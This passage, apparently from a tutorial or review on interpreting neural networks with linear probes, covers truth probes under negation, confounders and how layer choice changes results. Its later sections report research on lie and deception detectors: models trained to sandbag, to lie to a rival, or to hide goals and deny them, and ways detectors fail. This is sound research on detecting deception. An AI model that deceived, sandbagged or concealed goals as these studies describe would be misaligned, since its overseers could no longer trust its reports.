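Vicidomini also found the polarity-dependent direction without labelling any statement as negated. He took pairs of statements that differed only in one content word and in truth, some pairs affirmative and some negated. He subtracted one statement's activations from the other's in each pair and computed the direction along which these differences were largest. Its cosine was 0.959 with h and 0.157 with u. The algebra predicts this as well, because half of the differences point along u + h and half along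 u − h, and the direction that captures most of them is the longer of u and h. In a layer where u, the general part, was longer than h, the method would have found u instead.

### Reversed, missing or shifted

AUROC is a better measure than accuracy here. An AUROC near 0 inside a slice means the probe ranks nearly every positive example below nearly every negative one, so the information is in the activations but the probe uses it with the wrong sign. An AUROC near 0.5 means the probe's ranking is close to chance, either because the information is missing or because this probe cannot extract it.

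Low accuracy can also come from a uniform shift in the probe's scores. The word "not" changes the activations in ways unrelated to truth, and this may add the same amount to the score of every negated statement. If the shift is big enough, all of these statements fall on the same side of the threshold and accuracy drops to about 50%, even though the true ones all still score higher than the false ones. Moving the threshold for negated statements would then fix the errors without a new concept.

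Suppose that 40 of the 60 snow photographs show dogs and that the probe calls all 60 "not dog", making 40 errors. These errors could have several causes. If the dogs still score higher than the other animals in these photographs, snow has only lowered every score. If they score lower, the network may treat the combination of snow and dogs in an unusual way, and a revised concept is worth looking for.

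Levinstein and Herrmann trained a probe that detected only whether a statement was negated. They used contrast-consistent search, which needs no truth labels and trains the probe to assign a statement and its negation confident probabilities that add up to 1. At the last layer, the probe gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. This satisfied the training objective almost perfectly, but the probe's accuracy on truth was 55%. A probe that detects only the "not" is therefore near chance, and a strong reversal requires information about the fact as well.

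### How the reversal changes from layer to layer

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a linear probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training statements had the form "The city of Paris is in France", and the test statements included negated versions such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia".

The probes were nearly perfect on affirmative statements from layer 4, but on negated statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. By the middle layers this reversal had disappeared, and a probe trained only on affirmative statements worked well on both kinds.

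Poulis and colleagues then measured how much of the truth-related variance in the activations lies along each of the two directions.

| Layer | General direction | Polarity-dependent direction | What the algebra predicts for negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.10 | about 0.38 | Reversed |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | Near chance |
| 16 | Larger | Smaller, and shrinking | Correct |

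These shares cross at layer 12, between the reversed layers and the ones that work, which is where they should cross if they stand in for |u|² and |h|². But the two directions together account for less than half of the truth-related variance at layer 7 and about two thirds at layer 12.

Layer 12 is also the layer that Bürger and colleagues analysed. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction structure found there reflects "a stage of transition" in the model's processing rather than a universal property of how models represent truth. They describe the early probes as capturing sentence polarity, which is slightly misleading, since polarity alone would give an AUROC of 0.5 on a test set where every statement is negated. An AUROC near 0 is better explained if the early layers have already computed whether Paris is in Australia but have not yet combined that with the "not".

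A researcher who probed only layer 7 would find errors on almost every negated statement. The slice would pass any significance test, its description would be accurate, and the pattern would recur in new data. The researcher could still be wrong to conclude that the model takes "Paris is not in Australia" to be false, because a few layers later the activations separate such statements correctly.

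A mismatch at one layer is therefore weak evidence about the model as a whole. Once a slice is fixed, computing its AUROC at every layer takes little compute and does not reopen the choice of the main layer. An AUROC that starts near 0 and recovers suggests an unfinished computation, while one that stays low through the late layers is more likely to reflect a real difference. OthelloGPT's colour labels fit the second pattern. The accuracy of the linear colour probe stays between 74.4% and 75.0% at every layer after the earliest, so more processing does not turn ownership into a linear representation of colour.

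### Does the "stage" explanation fit the other studies?

Vicidomini found a strong reversal under negation halfway through Qwen2.5-1.5B, a relative depth at which the larger Llama model had mostly recovered. Recovery could come later in a small model. The study covers fourteen models, but its analysis of negation covers only two neighbouring layers of one model, so it doesn't show whether the polarity-dependent part fades in later layers. Vicidomini calls this part a genuine second dimension, and the measurements are consistent with either that description or one in which it fades.

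Levinstein and Herrmann's results are harder to reconcile. They probed the last, fourth-last and eighth-last layers of a 60-layer model, and most of their scores on negated statements were below chance. If the reversal were always an early stage, it should have disappeared by those layers. The discrepancy might come from their older model, their nonlinear probes, their more varied statements, or their use of accuracy, which a shifted threshold can lower. A layer-by-layer run on LLaMA-30b with a linear probe and AUROC would show whether the reversal ever disappears in that model.

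In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute the errors to the model. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations of those statements, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success.

| Model | Topics on which the probes succeeded |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
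| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

The type of probe made hardly any difference from Llama-2-13B-Chat onwards. Bao and colleagues take this as evidence that more capable models represent truth more consistently, and that the failures come from the model rather than the probe.

However, they used only one layer per model, layer 12 or 13 for the smaller models and layer 33 for the 70B ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, that is close to the crossing that Poulis and colleagues found in the instruct version, and four topics out of six is about what one would expect if some topics had crossed and others hadn't. The ranking of models may partly reflect how far past the crossing each chosen layer was. The 0.5 cutoff also hides the difference between an AUROC of 0.45, where the probe barely separates true negated statements from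 false ones, and one of 0.05, where it separates them well but with the sign reversed.

The published scores that Garg collected do not rise consistently with model capability either. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on affirmative statements about cities and tested them on negated ones. Accuracy was 75% for Llama-2-13B and 37% for the larger Llama-2-70B.

Garg also warns about below-chance scores in general. A classifier that used only the wording of the statements, with no language model, scored 35% on the same test. The negated dataset repeats every city-country pair from the affirmative one with "not" inserted and the label flipped, so a classifier that has memorised the pairs will get them wrong. On statements about which of two numbers is larger, the wording-only classifier scored 99% within its own dataset and 0% when the test statements said "smaller" instead.

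So a reversal can come from how the test set was built. Vicidomini avoided this by testing on facts that the probe had not seen. Poulis and colleagues used the same statements at every layer, and the reversal still disappeared in the middle of the network. Memorised pairs alone would not explain that disappearance.

### What the general direction leaves over

Averaging the affirmative and negated directions removes the errors on negated statements, but the result is still not a direction for truth in general. Poulis and colleagues tested probes on tasks that need more steps. Some required counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. Others were equations with one, two or three operations.

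At layer 25, a probe trained on simple city facts worked well on negations and on two facts joined by "and", but much worse on counting statements. Even a probe trained on counting statements about two cities, which a model can solve by checking each city separately, had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained directly on lists of five reached 0.82, so the activations contained some of the information in a direction that the other probe did not use. The drop began with lists of three. Performance on equations fell similarly with each added operation.

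The truth direction also depends on the wording around a statement. When Poulis and colleagues put a question about correctness before each statement and "Answer:" after it, the truth directions for simple facts became almost orthogonal to those found without the question, at least in the early and middle layers. Different ways of asking the question gave directions similar to one another.

A researcher who revised "true" to mean "true, with the negation taken into account" would therefore find a new pattern in the errors, on statements that take several steps to check. It is unclear whether this calls for another revision, because the model may be unable to count the cities reliably. If so, its activations lack the answer and relabelling would not help. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the model's own answers. They also point out that their harder statements are longer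 and that they tested only models of up to 9 billion parameters.

### When a revised concept counts as better

A researcher can make a pattern in the errors disappear by changing the labels. If a dog probe fails in snow, redefining the network's concept as "dog, except that in snow the answer is the opposite" removes the errors in snow. With 20 groups of photographs and the freedom to flip the labels in any of them, there are 2²⁰ (about a million) possible revised concepts, and some will fit the errors well by luck.

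Like a slice, a revised concept therefore has to fit data that wasn't used to choose it, such as newly collected photographs in snow. Data from a different source is better still. Adding negated statements about companies to the training set was a revision of sorts, and it improved Levinstein and Herrmann's probes, but the pattern remained because they were still wrong on at least 40% of the negated statements about science.

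The improvement also shouldn't come from extra flexibility in the probe. A nonlinear probe removes nearly all the errors on disc colour without any change of concept. Nanda guesses that it learned to extract who is playing White and which discs belong to the mover, then combined the two. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" does slightly better than the nonlinear probe, with the same number of weights as the linear colour probe, 1,536 for each square. Between the two linear probes, only the labels changed, while the network, the layers and the type of probe stayed fixed, so it is hard to credit the probe for the improvement.

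A revised concept should also have its own floor and random-label control, since the new labels may be easier to predict from surface features. For a product such as c = m · t, one control is to replace t with an irrelevant two-way split of the positions, such as whether the game's number in the dataset is odd or even, and relabel the discs accordingly. The algebra implies that a linear probe should fail on these labels. If it could read them too, its success with "mine" and "yours" would mean much less.

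A new concept is much more credible if it predicts something that nobody used in choosing it, as "mine or yours" does. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to the mover's earlier moves or only to the opponent's, and Hazineh and colleagues found the same in their own network. Such heads make much more sense in a network organised around ownership than in one organised around colour. Both groups also changed the activations along the new directions and saw the network's predicted moves change.

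A concept that passes all of these tests may not be the only one that does. Levinstein and Herrmann list many candidates that agree with truth on any dataset that people can label with confidence, such as "true and commonly believed" or "true and easily verified online". The general direction handles negation well, but so would a direction for any of these candidates, because when it is common knowledge that a claim is false, it can also be common knowledge that its negation is true. Testing on facts that most people get wrong would help separate truth from "true and commonly believed".

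It is also unclear how much a revised concept tells us when it is a simple function of the old one. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can work out ownership from colour, or colour from ownership. The failure of the linear colour probe fits two of the six explanations of a residual equally well: the probe was too weak to multiply, or the model has a different concept. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a network that computes gravity and contains a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. A researcher would call this representation nonlinear when looking for distance but linear when looking for squared distance.

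For numerical concepts of this kind, the residuals can suggest how to revise the concept. If the network stores squared distance and a linear probe is trained to predict distance from it, the best-fitting line is too high at both ends of the range and too low in the middle, so the residuals form an arch when plotted against the probe's predictions. Relabelling the data with squared distance flattens the arch. The researcher has then learned which quantity the network stores, which is useful but a much smaller discovery than finding that the network represents the wrong objects as far apart.

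## Ruling out that the probe learned the wrong thing

Revising a concept makes sense only if the pattern in the probe's errors comes from the network. The pattern can also come from a correlation in the probe's training data, as when a probe trained to detect dogs has learned to detect grass instead.

### Finding horses without training on one

*Probing the Probes* measures how far a probe can get on such correlations alone. The researchers used the activations of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and 148 kinds of object. For horses, the procedure was:

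1. Train an ordinary linear probe on 50 photographs with a horse and 50 without.
2. Run it on more photographs without horses and keep 50 that it wrongly accepts.
3. Train a second probe to tell those 50 false positives from the 50 photographs without horses in step 1.
4. Test both probes on 100 new photographs with horses and 100 without.

The second probe's training data contain no horses. Even so, the second probes averaged 74% accuracy across all the concepts, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones. The weights of the two kinds of probe had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for probes for two different but related objects, sinks and toilets.

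The researchers conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from things that merely accompany the concept. In step 3, however, the labels exactly match the first probe's classifications, because it classified all the false positives as horses and had fitted its training data perfectly. A second probe that reproduces those classifications will also reproduce any real ability the first has to detect horses. For example, a cow might be a false positive because the first probe responds to long faces and four legs, which are part of how a horse looks. The 74% therefore overstates how well a probe can do using confounders alone.

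Another test in the same paper avoids this problem by replacing the backgrounds of the test photographs with random images that did not contain the object. The ordinary probes' accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, a loss of about 85% of their advantage over guessing. Part of that drop may have occurred because pasting an object onto a random background confuses the network itself. But the accuracy of probes trained with outlines of the objects fell only from 63% to 59%, so some of the information survived.

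Some confounders are hard to guess in advance. Probes for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the image, perhaps because sky in the corners suggests an outdoor photograph.

### How a confounder gets into the weights

A short calculation shows why a probe can rely on a confounder even when the network represents the concept. Let c be +1 for a photograph with a dog and −1 for one without, and let s be +1 for grass and −1 for no grass. Suppose the activations carry a clean grass signal, s, and a noisy dog signal, c plus random noise with variance τ². If each value is equally common and ρ is the correlation between c and s in the training data, the linear probe with the smallest squared error has these weights:

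weight on the dog signal = (1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² + τ²)

weight on the grass signal = ρτ² / (1 − ρ² + τ²)

Suppose dogs and grass are either both present or both absent in 95% of the training photographs, so that ρ = 0.9, and let τ² = 1. The weights are then 0.16 for the dog signal and 0.76 for grass. The probe is right on nearly all of these photographs and wrong on nearly all the others, so its accuracy is 95%. With normally distributed noise, a probe that ignored grass would reach only 84%.

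In this example, the dog signal is equally good on every background, yet the probe misses nearly every dog in snow. These errors would recur in new data, although they come entirely from the training photographs.

By the same formula, the remedy is to use training photographs in which dogs and grass vary independently, which makes both ρ and the weight on grass zero. Accuracy on the original kind of photograph drops to 84%, but the errors no longer depend on the background. A few counterexamples are not enough. Even if a quarter of the training photographs break the pattern, the probe is right on only about 63% of such photographs.

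### When truth and the expected answer coincide

If ρ is 1, the training data cannot show which of two things a probe has learned. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this "perfect aliasing" and demonstrates it with a game. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival.

With an ally, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so training a probe on either label produces the same probe. With a rival, they are always opposite. For a probe trained only on ally conversations and tested on rival ones, it follows that

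AUROC for truth + AUROC for the expected answer = 1

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B on this game with rewards until it lied to the rival in every test conversation. At the final layer, the ally-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.994 for the expected answer and 0.006 for truth, so it was tracking the expected answer. Someone who took it for a truth probe might wrongly conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth. When Jayabahu trained the probe on both kinds of conversation, the AUROC for truth on the same test activations rose to 1.000.

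Truth in this game is the expected answer multiplied by +1 for an ally or −1 for a rival, a product like disc colour in Othello. No linear probe could recover that product from the two signals alone, so the activations must also contain the truth value itself, though it may be copied from the prompt. The mixed training set was also twice as large, so decorrelation may not explain the whole gain.

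A probe can be highly accurate on held-out ally conversations and still have learned the wrong thing. Jayabahu compared two probes on Llama-3.1-8B, one retrained for a new version of the prompt and one kept unchanged from a reference version. Both were perfect on ally conversations with the new prompt, but on rival ones the retrained probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the unchanged probe 0.986. An apparent difference between two prompts or two models can therefore come from retraining the probe, so it is worth also scoring both with the same unchanged probe.

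### Lie detectors and conspiracy theorists

Probes for lying face the same ambiguity in more realistic conversations. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts for 15 characters who reject basic facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Three language models answered 1,486 questions, such as whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged on a film set, once in character and once as a helpful assistant.

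The researchers tested eight published probes for truth, lying or deception, plus their own chat adaptation of one of them. When each answer followed the prompt that produced it, most of the published probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But every true answer followed the assistant prompt and every false one followed a character prompt, so a probe could have scored perfectly just by distinguishing the prompts.

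In the shared-prompt test, both answers follow the character's prompt, so the prompt no longer predicts the label. Two other correlations reverse, because the true answer is now the less likely one and goes against the instruction to play the character.

Three further test sets separate the possible confounders. In each one, the true answer is on the wrong side of the confounder:

| Confounder | Example | True answer | False answer |
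|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | A long quiz has rewarded false answers, and the next question is whether 11 is prime | Yes (very unlikely) | No (very likely) |
| Persona belief | Nora privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but the answer may agree or disagree with her | 42 | 13 |
| Instruction compliance | The answer to 7 + 6 must be in square brackets | (13) | [11] |

Other compliance questions require parentheses, so a probe cannot do well just by preferring one kind of bracket. These are the AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones on Llama 3.3 70B:

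| Probe's training data | Original prompts | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |

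All but one of the published probes scored below 0.4 on the compliance test. The exception scored 0.956 but scored 0.000 on persona belief, so it was hardly a better truth detector.

The probe in the third row, from *Did you lie?* (2026), reads a model's activations at its reply when it is asked whether its previous answer was a lie. This probe's fall to 0.328 does not seem to come from inserting answers that the model would not have written under that prompt. When von Klinski and colleagues put both answers under the assistant prompt, where one of them is just as out of place, the probe scored 0.991.

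Compliance does not explain all the results, though. The probe in the bottom row had the worst compliance score of the four but the best score with the shared prompt, where the true answer also goes against instructions. Perhaps breaking a formatting rule and breaking character affect the activations differently.

### A repaired training set

To fix the problem, von Klinski and colleagues started with the data in the first row of that table, which contain affirmative and negated statements, and added questions whose prompts require a false answer. On these questions, the true answer breaks the instruction and is unlikely. For example, one prompt tells the model always to answer "No" and then asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training set includes both replies and labels "Yes" as true.

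| Model | Shared prompt, before | Shared prompt, after | Compliance, before | Compliance, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.885 | 0.976 | 0.105 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.668 | 0.900 | 0.035 | 0.988 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.215 | 0.988 | 0.044 | 1.000 |

The new questions also introduced another topic, chemical symbols, but leaving it out made almost no difference on Llama. The researchers say the high compliance scores are unsurprising because they built the training data to separate truth from compliance. The shared-prompt scores are better evidence, since the training data contained no characters. These scores show that the activations did separate true answers from false ones, and that the earlier probes had used the wrong direction.

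Other confounders probably remain, so a probe can pass tests for every confounder its designers thought of and still fail badly. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000 on the likelihood test set, 1.000 on persona belief and 0.990 on compliance, but only 0.171 with the shared prompt. Something those three test sets don't cover must have reversed its ranking.

The repaired probe also scored lowest on a fictional character on every model. On Gemma 3, for example, it scored 0.693 on the British wizard. The researchers suggest that models may mix facts about well-documented fictional worlds with facts about the real one. That would be a real difference in the model's concept, but the labels are worth checking first. One of the wizard's questions is whether a winged horse is a living animal, and a person might reasonably answer it from within the story.

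### Clues in the text

Sometimes the confounder is in the text itself. For example, a probe may be trained to detect sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. If the prompt asks for poor performance, or the model writes out a plan to fail, the probe can detect those words without detecting anything about the model's intentions.

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tests this by removing the revealing text, which lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points depending on the setting. The researchers also trained models to sandbag or give biased answers without putting the behaviour into words. Probes had an AUROC of 0.51 on the sandbagging models, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered test, and 0.58 on the biased models, compared with 0.74.

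An AUROC of 0.51 is close to chance, but the textual clues may not account for the whole drop. The researchers changed the models as well as the text, and a model that has learned to give wrong answers may not represent them as deliberate failures. *Did you lie?* raises a similar concern about models trained to lie, which may not hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. If so, the labels are wrong, and even a perfect probe would score poorly against them.

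A probe meant to detect dishonesty can also learn which model wrote the text. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues trained probes on text embeddings rather than on a model's activations. The probes caught 89% of sandbagged answers when the honest and sandbagged texts came from a mixture of models, but only 2% when both came from the same model. They could also tell one model's honest answers from another's, which a dishonesty detector should not be able to do.

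That last comparison is a useful control for other concepts. A researcher with a dog probe could compare its scores on photographs without dogs, half taken on grass and half in snow. If the scores differ a lot between the two halves, the probe is responding to the background or something correlated with it.

### More than the model's confidence

A truth probe might also just recover how confident the model is in its answer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this on 15 models. For each dataset, they kept the half of the claims on which a model's yes/no answer was most confident, then subtracted the AUROC of the model's own answer from the probe's. A positive difference means the probe ranked the claims better than the model's stated confidence did.

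| Dataset | Confident answers that were wrong | Median gain, mean-difference probe | Median gain, logistic probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 39% | +0.18 | +0.30 |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 26% | +0.05 | +0.02 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 18% | +0.01 | +0.07 |
| BoolQ (questions about a passage) | 17% | +0.02 | +0.12 |

On TruthfulQA, both kinds of probe beat the model's confidence for all 15 models. The gains elsewhere are mostly small, partly because models are usually right when they are confident, which leaves a probe less to add. A gain rules out confidence as the full explanation, but the probe may still be using some other clue in its labelled training data.

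### The same denial from two models

Probes for lying may still work despite these failures. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built a training set of 163,016 conversations in which the text is enough to determine whether the model's last statement is false. Many end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and the model's reply, and the set includes all four combinations of honest and dishonest first answers with honest and dishonest replies. If the four combinations are equally common, neither whether the first answer was honest nor the word "Yes" predicts on its own whether the reply is a lie.

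They then tested probes on falsehoods that nobody could identify from the text. Two models were each trained to pursue a different hidden goal and deny it. When both deny having the same goal, one is lying and the other is telling the truth. With the models' written reasoning removed, the transcripts are structurally identical. A probe that combines activations from many layers and tokens separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. It caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

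Across eight models with hidden goals, the lie detector's AUROC was above 0.90 for five, just over 0.80 for two and 0.63 for the last, a model trained to do badly at mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues think this model did not believe it had the goal when they asked. If so, its denial was honest and the label was wrong. The AUROC for this model rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. That supports their explanation, which needs this kind of independent evidence because anyone could excuse a failed lie detector by saying that the model believed what it said.

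The probes were not clearly better than asking the model. Hollinsworth and colleagues measured how likely each model was to admit to a lie when asked, even if it then denied lying. This measure had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

### Whose belief counts as the truth?

One of the eight models has learned to play two characters. It steers paying business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and denies doing so, but behaves normally with free users. The probe separated the model's false denials from honest ones almost perfectly with business customers, but flagged only 2% of the same denials with free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character free users meet may "believe" it has no hidden goal. If the labels record that character's belief, the probe correctly passed 98% of the denials as honest; otherwise,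 it missed 98% of the lies.

Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model believes as a helpful assistant, even if the statement fits the character the model is playing. They chose this rule for safety reasons, since a false statement about medicine can harm a user whatever role the model is playing. Before labelling an answer, they ask the model the same question five times in its assistant role, and they keep the question only if those answers agree with the facts.

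If the label followed the character's belief instead, every label in the shared-prompt test would reverse, and each AUROC would become one minus its old value. The "Did you lie?" probe's AUROC on Gemma 4 would change from 0.171, a serious failure, to 0.829, a fairly good result. Retraining the probe can't settle which labeling rule to use, because that depends on what the researcher wants to measure.

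Experiments can show whether the model's representation of truth moves when it takes on a role. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five general types of person from the past. They measured whether false claims that the character would have believed moved towards "true" on a truth probe, scaled so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. They also had the model assert each claim and then challenged it.

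| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Movement towards "true" | Claims defended when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| Deeper training on the character's outlook | 0.12 | 62% |
| Training that causes emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% |

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task, in this case giving bad medical advice. The bottom row is only roughly comparable to the rest because it uses different false claims, and the movement was measured on those that deny or praise historical atrocities. Simply prompting the model to play a character also changed what it said much more than it changed the probe's readings.

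In ordinary role-play, the assistant's belief seems a reasonable label to use, because the model still mostly represents the character's claims as false and usually retracts them. After deeper training, the assistant's belief may have changed, so labels based on the original model's answers could be out of date. A researcher would need to question the retrained model as well.

This evidence depends on truth probes, which Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. They trained their probes on plain true and false statements, without the added questions that fixed von Klinski and colleagues' probe. They also read the activations with the claims in the user's message, which is a weaker test of what happens when the model makes the claim itself. When challenged, models defended about 7% of claims with low probe scores and 27% of those with high scores,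 which gives the probes some support.

### Retrain and check the same errors

If a slice of errors persists on new data, the next step is to retrain the probe on data where the concept and the suspected confounder vary independently. If the errors disappear, the original probe caused them. If they remain, it becomes more likely that the model's concept differs from ours.

For the dog probe, the researcher needs about equal numbers of photographs of dogs on grass, dogs elsewhere, other things on grass and other things elsewhere. The new training set is better without snow, because a probe trained on labelled dogs in snow may learn a special correction for them. If the dogs elsewhere are on roads, sofas and beaches, the probe has to generalize to snow. The total number of photographs, the layer and the kind of probe should stay the same, so that only the correlation between dogs and grass changes.

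If the errors in snow disappear, the activations contain a representation of "dog" that works in snow, and the original errors are no longer evidence that they lack one. The model could still be using something else to produce its answers.

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) gives an example of errors that persist. Lampinen, Li and colleagues trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to tell factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions. When a prompt announced that it was "opposite day" and showed some reversed answers, the probe's ranking also reversed. They suspected the probe was detecting which answer the model was supposed to give, so they retrained it with opposite-day examples labelled according to the facts.

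The retrained probe still reversed in other conversations. The researchers replayed one about whether the model is conscious and another in which the model talks about chakras and eventually calls itself a god. In both, the probe ranked answers to general science questions correctly but reversed on questions about the conversation's topic. The reversal appeared about a third of the way through the network, as soon as the probe could read factuality reliably, and lasted through the later layers. It therefore doesn't seem to come from unfinished computation, which can reverse truth probes on negated statements.

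The model's concept may be closer to "true in this conversation" than to "true", but other explanations remain possible. People dispute whether models have experiences, so some labels in the first conversation are debatable, though the chakra conversation has clearer answers. Opposite day separates truth from following an instruction, but not from what the character in the conversation believes. Von Klinski and colleagues' repaired probe, trained on similarly reversed answers, scored 0.900 on the same Gemma model under a character's prompt. Running that probe on Lampinen and colleagues' conversations would help show whether the difference comes from the probe or from the length and content of the conversation.

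How much a persistent error should change a researcher's mind depends on how good the retraining was. Suppose the researcher initially thinks a mismatch is 30% likely and a faulty probe 70% likely. Suppose also that if there is a mismatch, retraining still removes the errors 20% of the time, because the activations may carry the human concept even if the model does not use it.

| Chance that retraining fixes a faulty probe | Chance of a mismatch if the errors disappear | Chance of a mismatch if the errors stay |
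|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 77% |
| 50% | 15% | 41% |

The bottom row is more realistic when the researcher has only guessed at the confounder. A faulty probe is still the more likely explanation after one such attempt, so it makes sense to try a second confounder before claiming that the model's concept differs from ours.

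## Checking whether the model acts on the different concept

If the dog probe still fails in snow after retraining, the activations probably carry something other than our concept of a dog. But a network can carry a quantity in its activations without using it to produce an answer, in which case the mismatch doesn't affect what the model does.

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) found that a probe can read information that a network does not use. Their network counts black shapes in an image, which it divides into square patches with separate activations for each. In the final layers, a linear probe could read the total count from a single patch containing a shape with more than 90% accuracy. The researchers then used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the network into another. Replacing a patch's final-layer activations with those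 for the same patch in an image with a different count did not change the network's answer. The same swap in the middle layers did change the answer, although probes read the count there much less accurately. A probe's errors on the final-layer patches would therefore concern information that the network no longer uses.

The layer where a probe reads a concept best can be many layers before those where changing the concept's representation has an effect. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a probe could best read a conversation partner's expertise at layer 8 of a language model, but changing the representation there had no effect. Changes began to have an effect only near layer 36. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites similar work on the human visual system, in which researchers could read an object's category from much of the system, but only some of those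 readings predicted how people categorised the object.

### Do the probe and the model fail on the same inputs?

The easiest test is to compare errors case by case. The researcher asks the model a question about each input whose answer depends on the concept, such as "Is there a dog in this picture?", and then sorts the inputs into four groups.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe right** | No sign of a mismatch | The activations carry our concept, but the answer depends on something else |
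| **Probe wrong** | The probe is faulty, or it reads something the model does not use | The model may be using a different concept |

Inputs that the probe and the model both get wrong are the best evidence that the model is using a different concept, though a wrong label or an unreadable photograph would also produce such inputs. Some shared errors will happen by chance, so the researcher has to work out how many to expect.

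Say the researcher collects 100 new photographs of dogs in snow. The probe misses 60 of the dogs and the model misses 50. If the two sets of errors were unrelated, they would share about 60 × 50 / 100 = 30 photographs. The expected numbers are in brackets:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probe right** | 36 (20) | 4 (20) | 40 |
| **Probe wrong** | 14 (30) | 46 (30) | 60 |
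| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The probe and the model share 46 errors, more than six standard deviations above the expected 30. They agree on 82 photographs, compared with 50 expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Another network and its probe could have the same error rates but share only 31 errors, in which case the probe's errors would be of little use for predicting the model's.

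All the photographs in this example show dogs because adding wolves could make the probe and model agree without using the same concept. If both answered "not dog" to nearly everything in snow, they would agree on nearly every photograph. Gorbett and colleagues had this problem when comparing errors across models. Pairs of models had a false agreement rate of 30.2%, partly because the models answered "true" so often. The rate fell to 13.3% when the researchers lowered the share of "true" answers to match that of their mean-difference probes. Making separate tables for dogs and other animals avoids the problem.

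Shared difficulty is harder to rule out. Any network may misclassify a photograph of a dog half buried in a snowdrift. One check is to run an unrelated classifier with a similar error rate on the same photographs. If its errors overlap with the probe's as much as the model's do, the photographs are probably just hard.

### Similar error rates, different mistakes

In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) show why overall error rates are not enough. They made images in 18 invented classes, each defined by a layout, a shape and a type of edge. For example, a "dax" had smooth ovals in a horizontal row, and a "blick" differed from it only in shape. At each layer of several image networks, they trained separate probes for layout, shape and edge, and combined the three outputs to predict the class. They also trained a classifier to predict the class directly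 from the same layer.

If the class prediction depends on the three parts, a dax whose ovals the shape probe misclassifies as rectangles should be classified as a blick. The two methods had similar accuracy for most networks, but in most of them the two sets of predictions were only weakly related on individual images until the final layer.

Lovering and Pavlick call the result inconclusive. If a layer does not distinguish ovals from rectangles, both methods have to guess, and their guesses will often differ even if they depend on the same poor information. The researchers also trained the direct classifier, so at the earlier layers they were comparing two kinds of probe.

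Knowing how confident the probe and the model are can help in guessing what a disagreement between them means. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared linear truth probes with the answers of two older language models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. Most disagreements occurred when the probe or the model was unsure. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong were common in only one of three datasets, and that dataset also had many probe errors.

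They also averaged the probe's and the model's probabilities, with weights chosen on validation data. On science questions, GPT-J's answers were 84.1% accurate, the probe 88.6% and the average 90.5%. The improvement means the model's answers contained useful information that the probe's reading did not. A researcher can run this test on any probe. If averaging improves accuracy, the probe has captured at most part of what the model uses.

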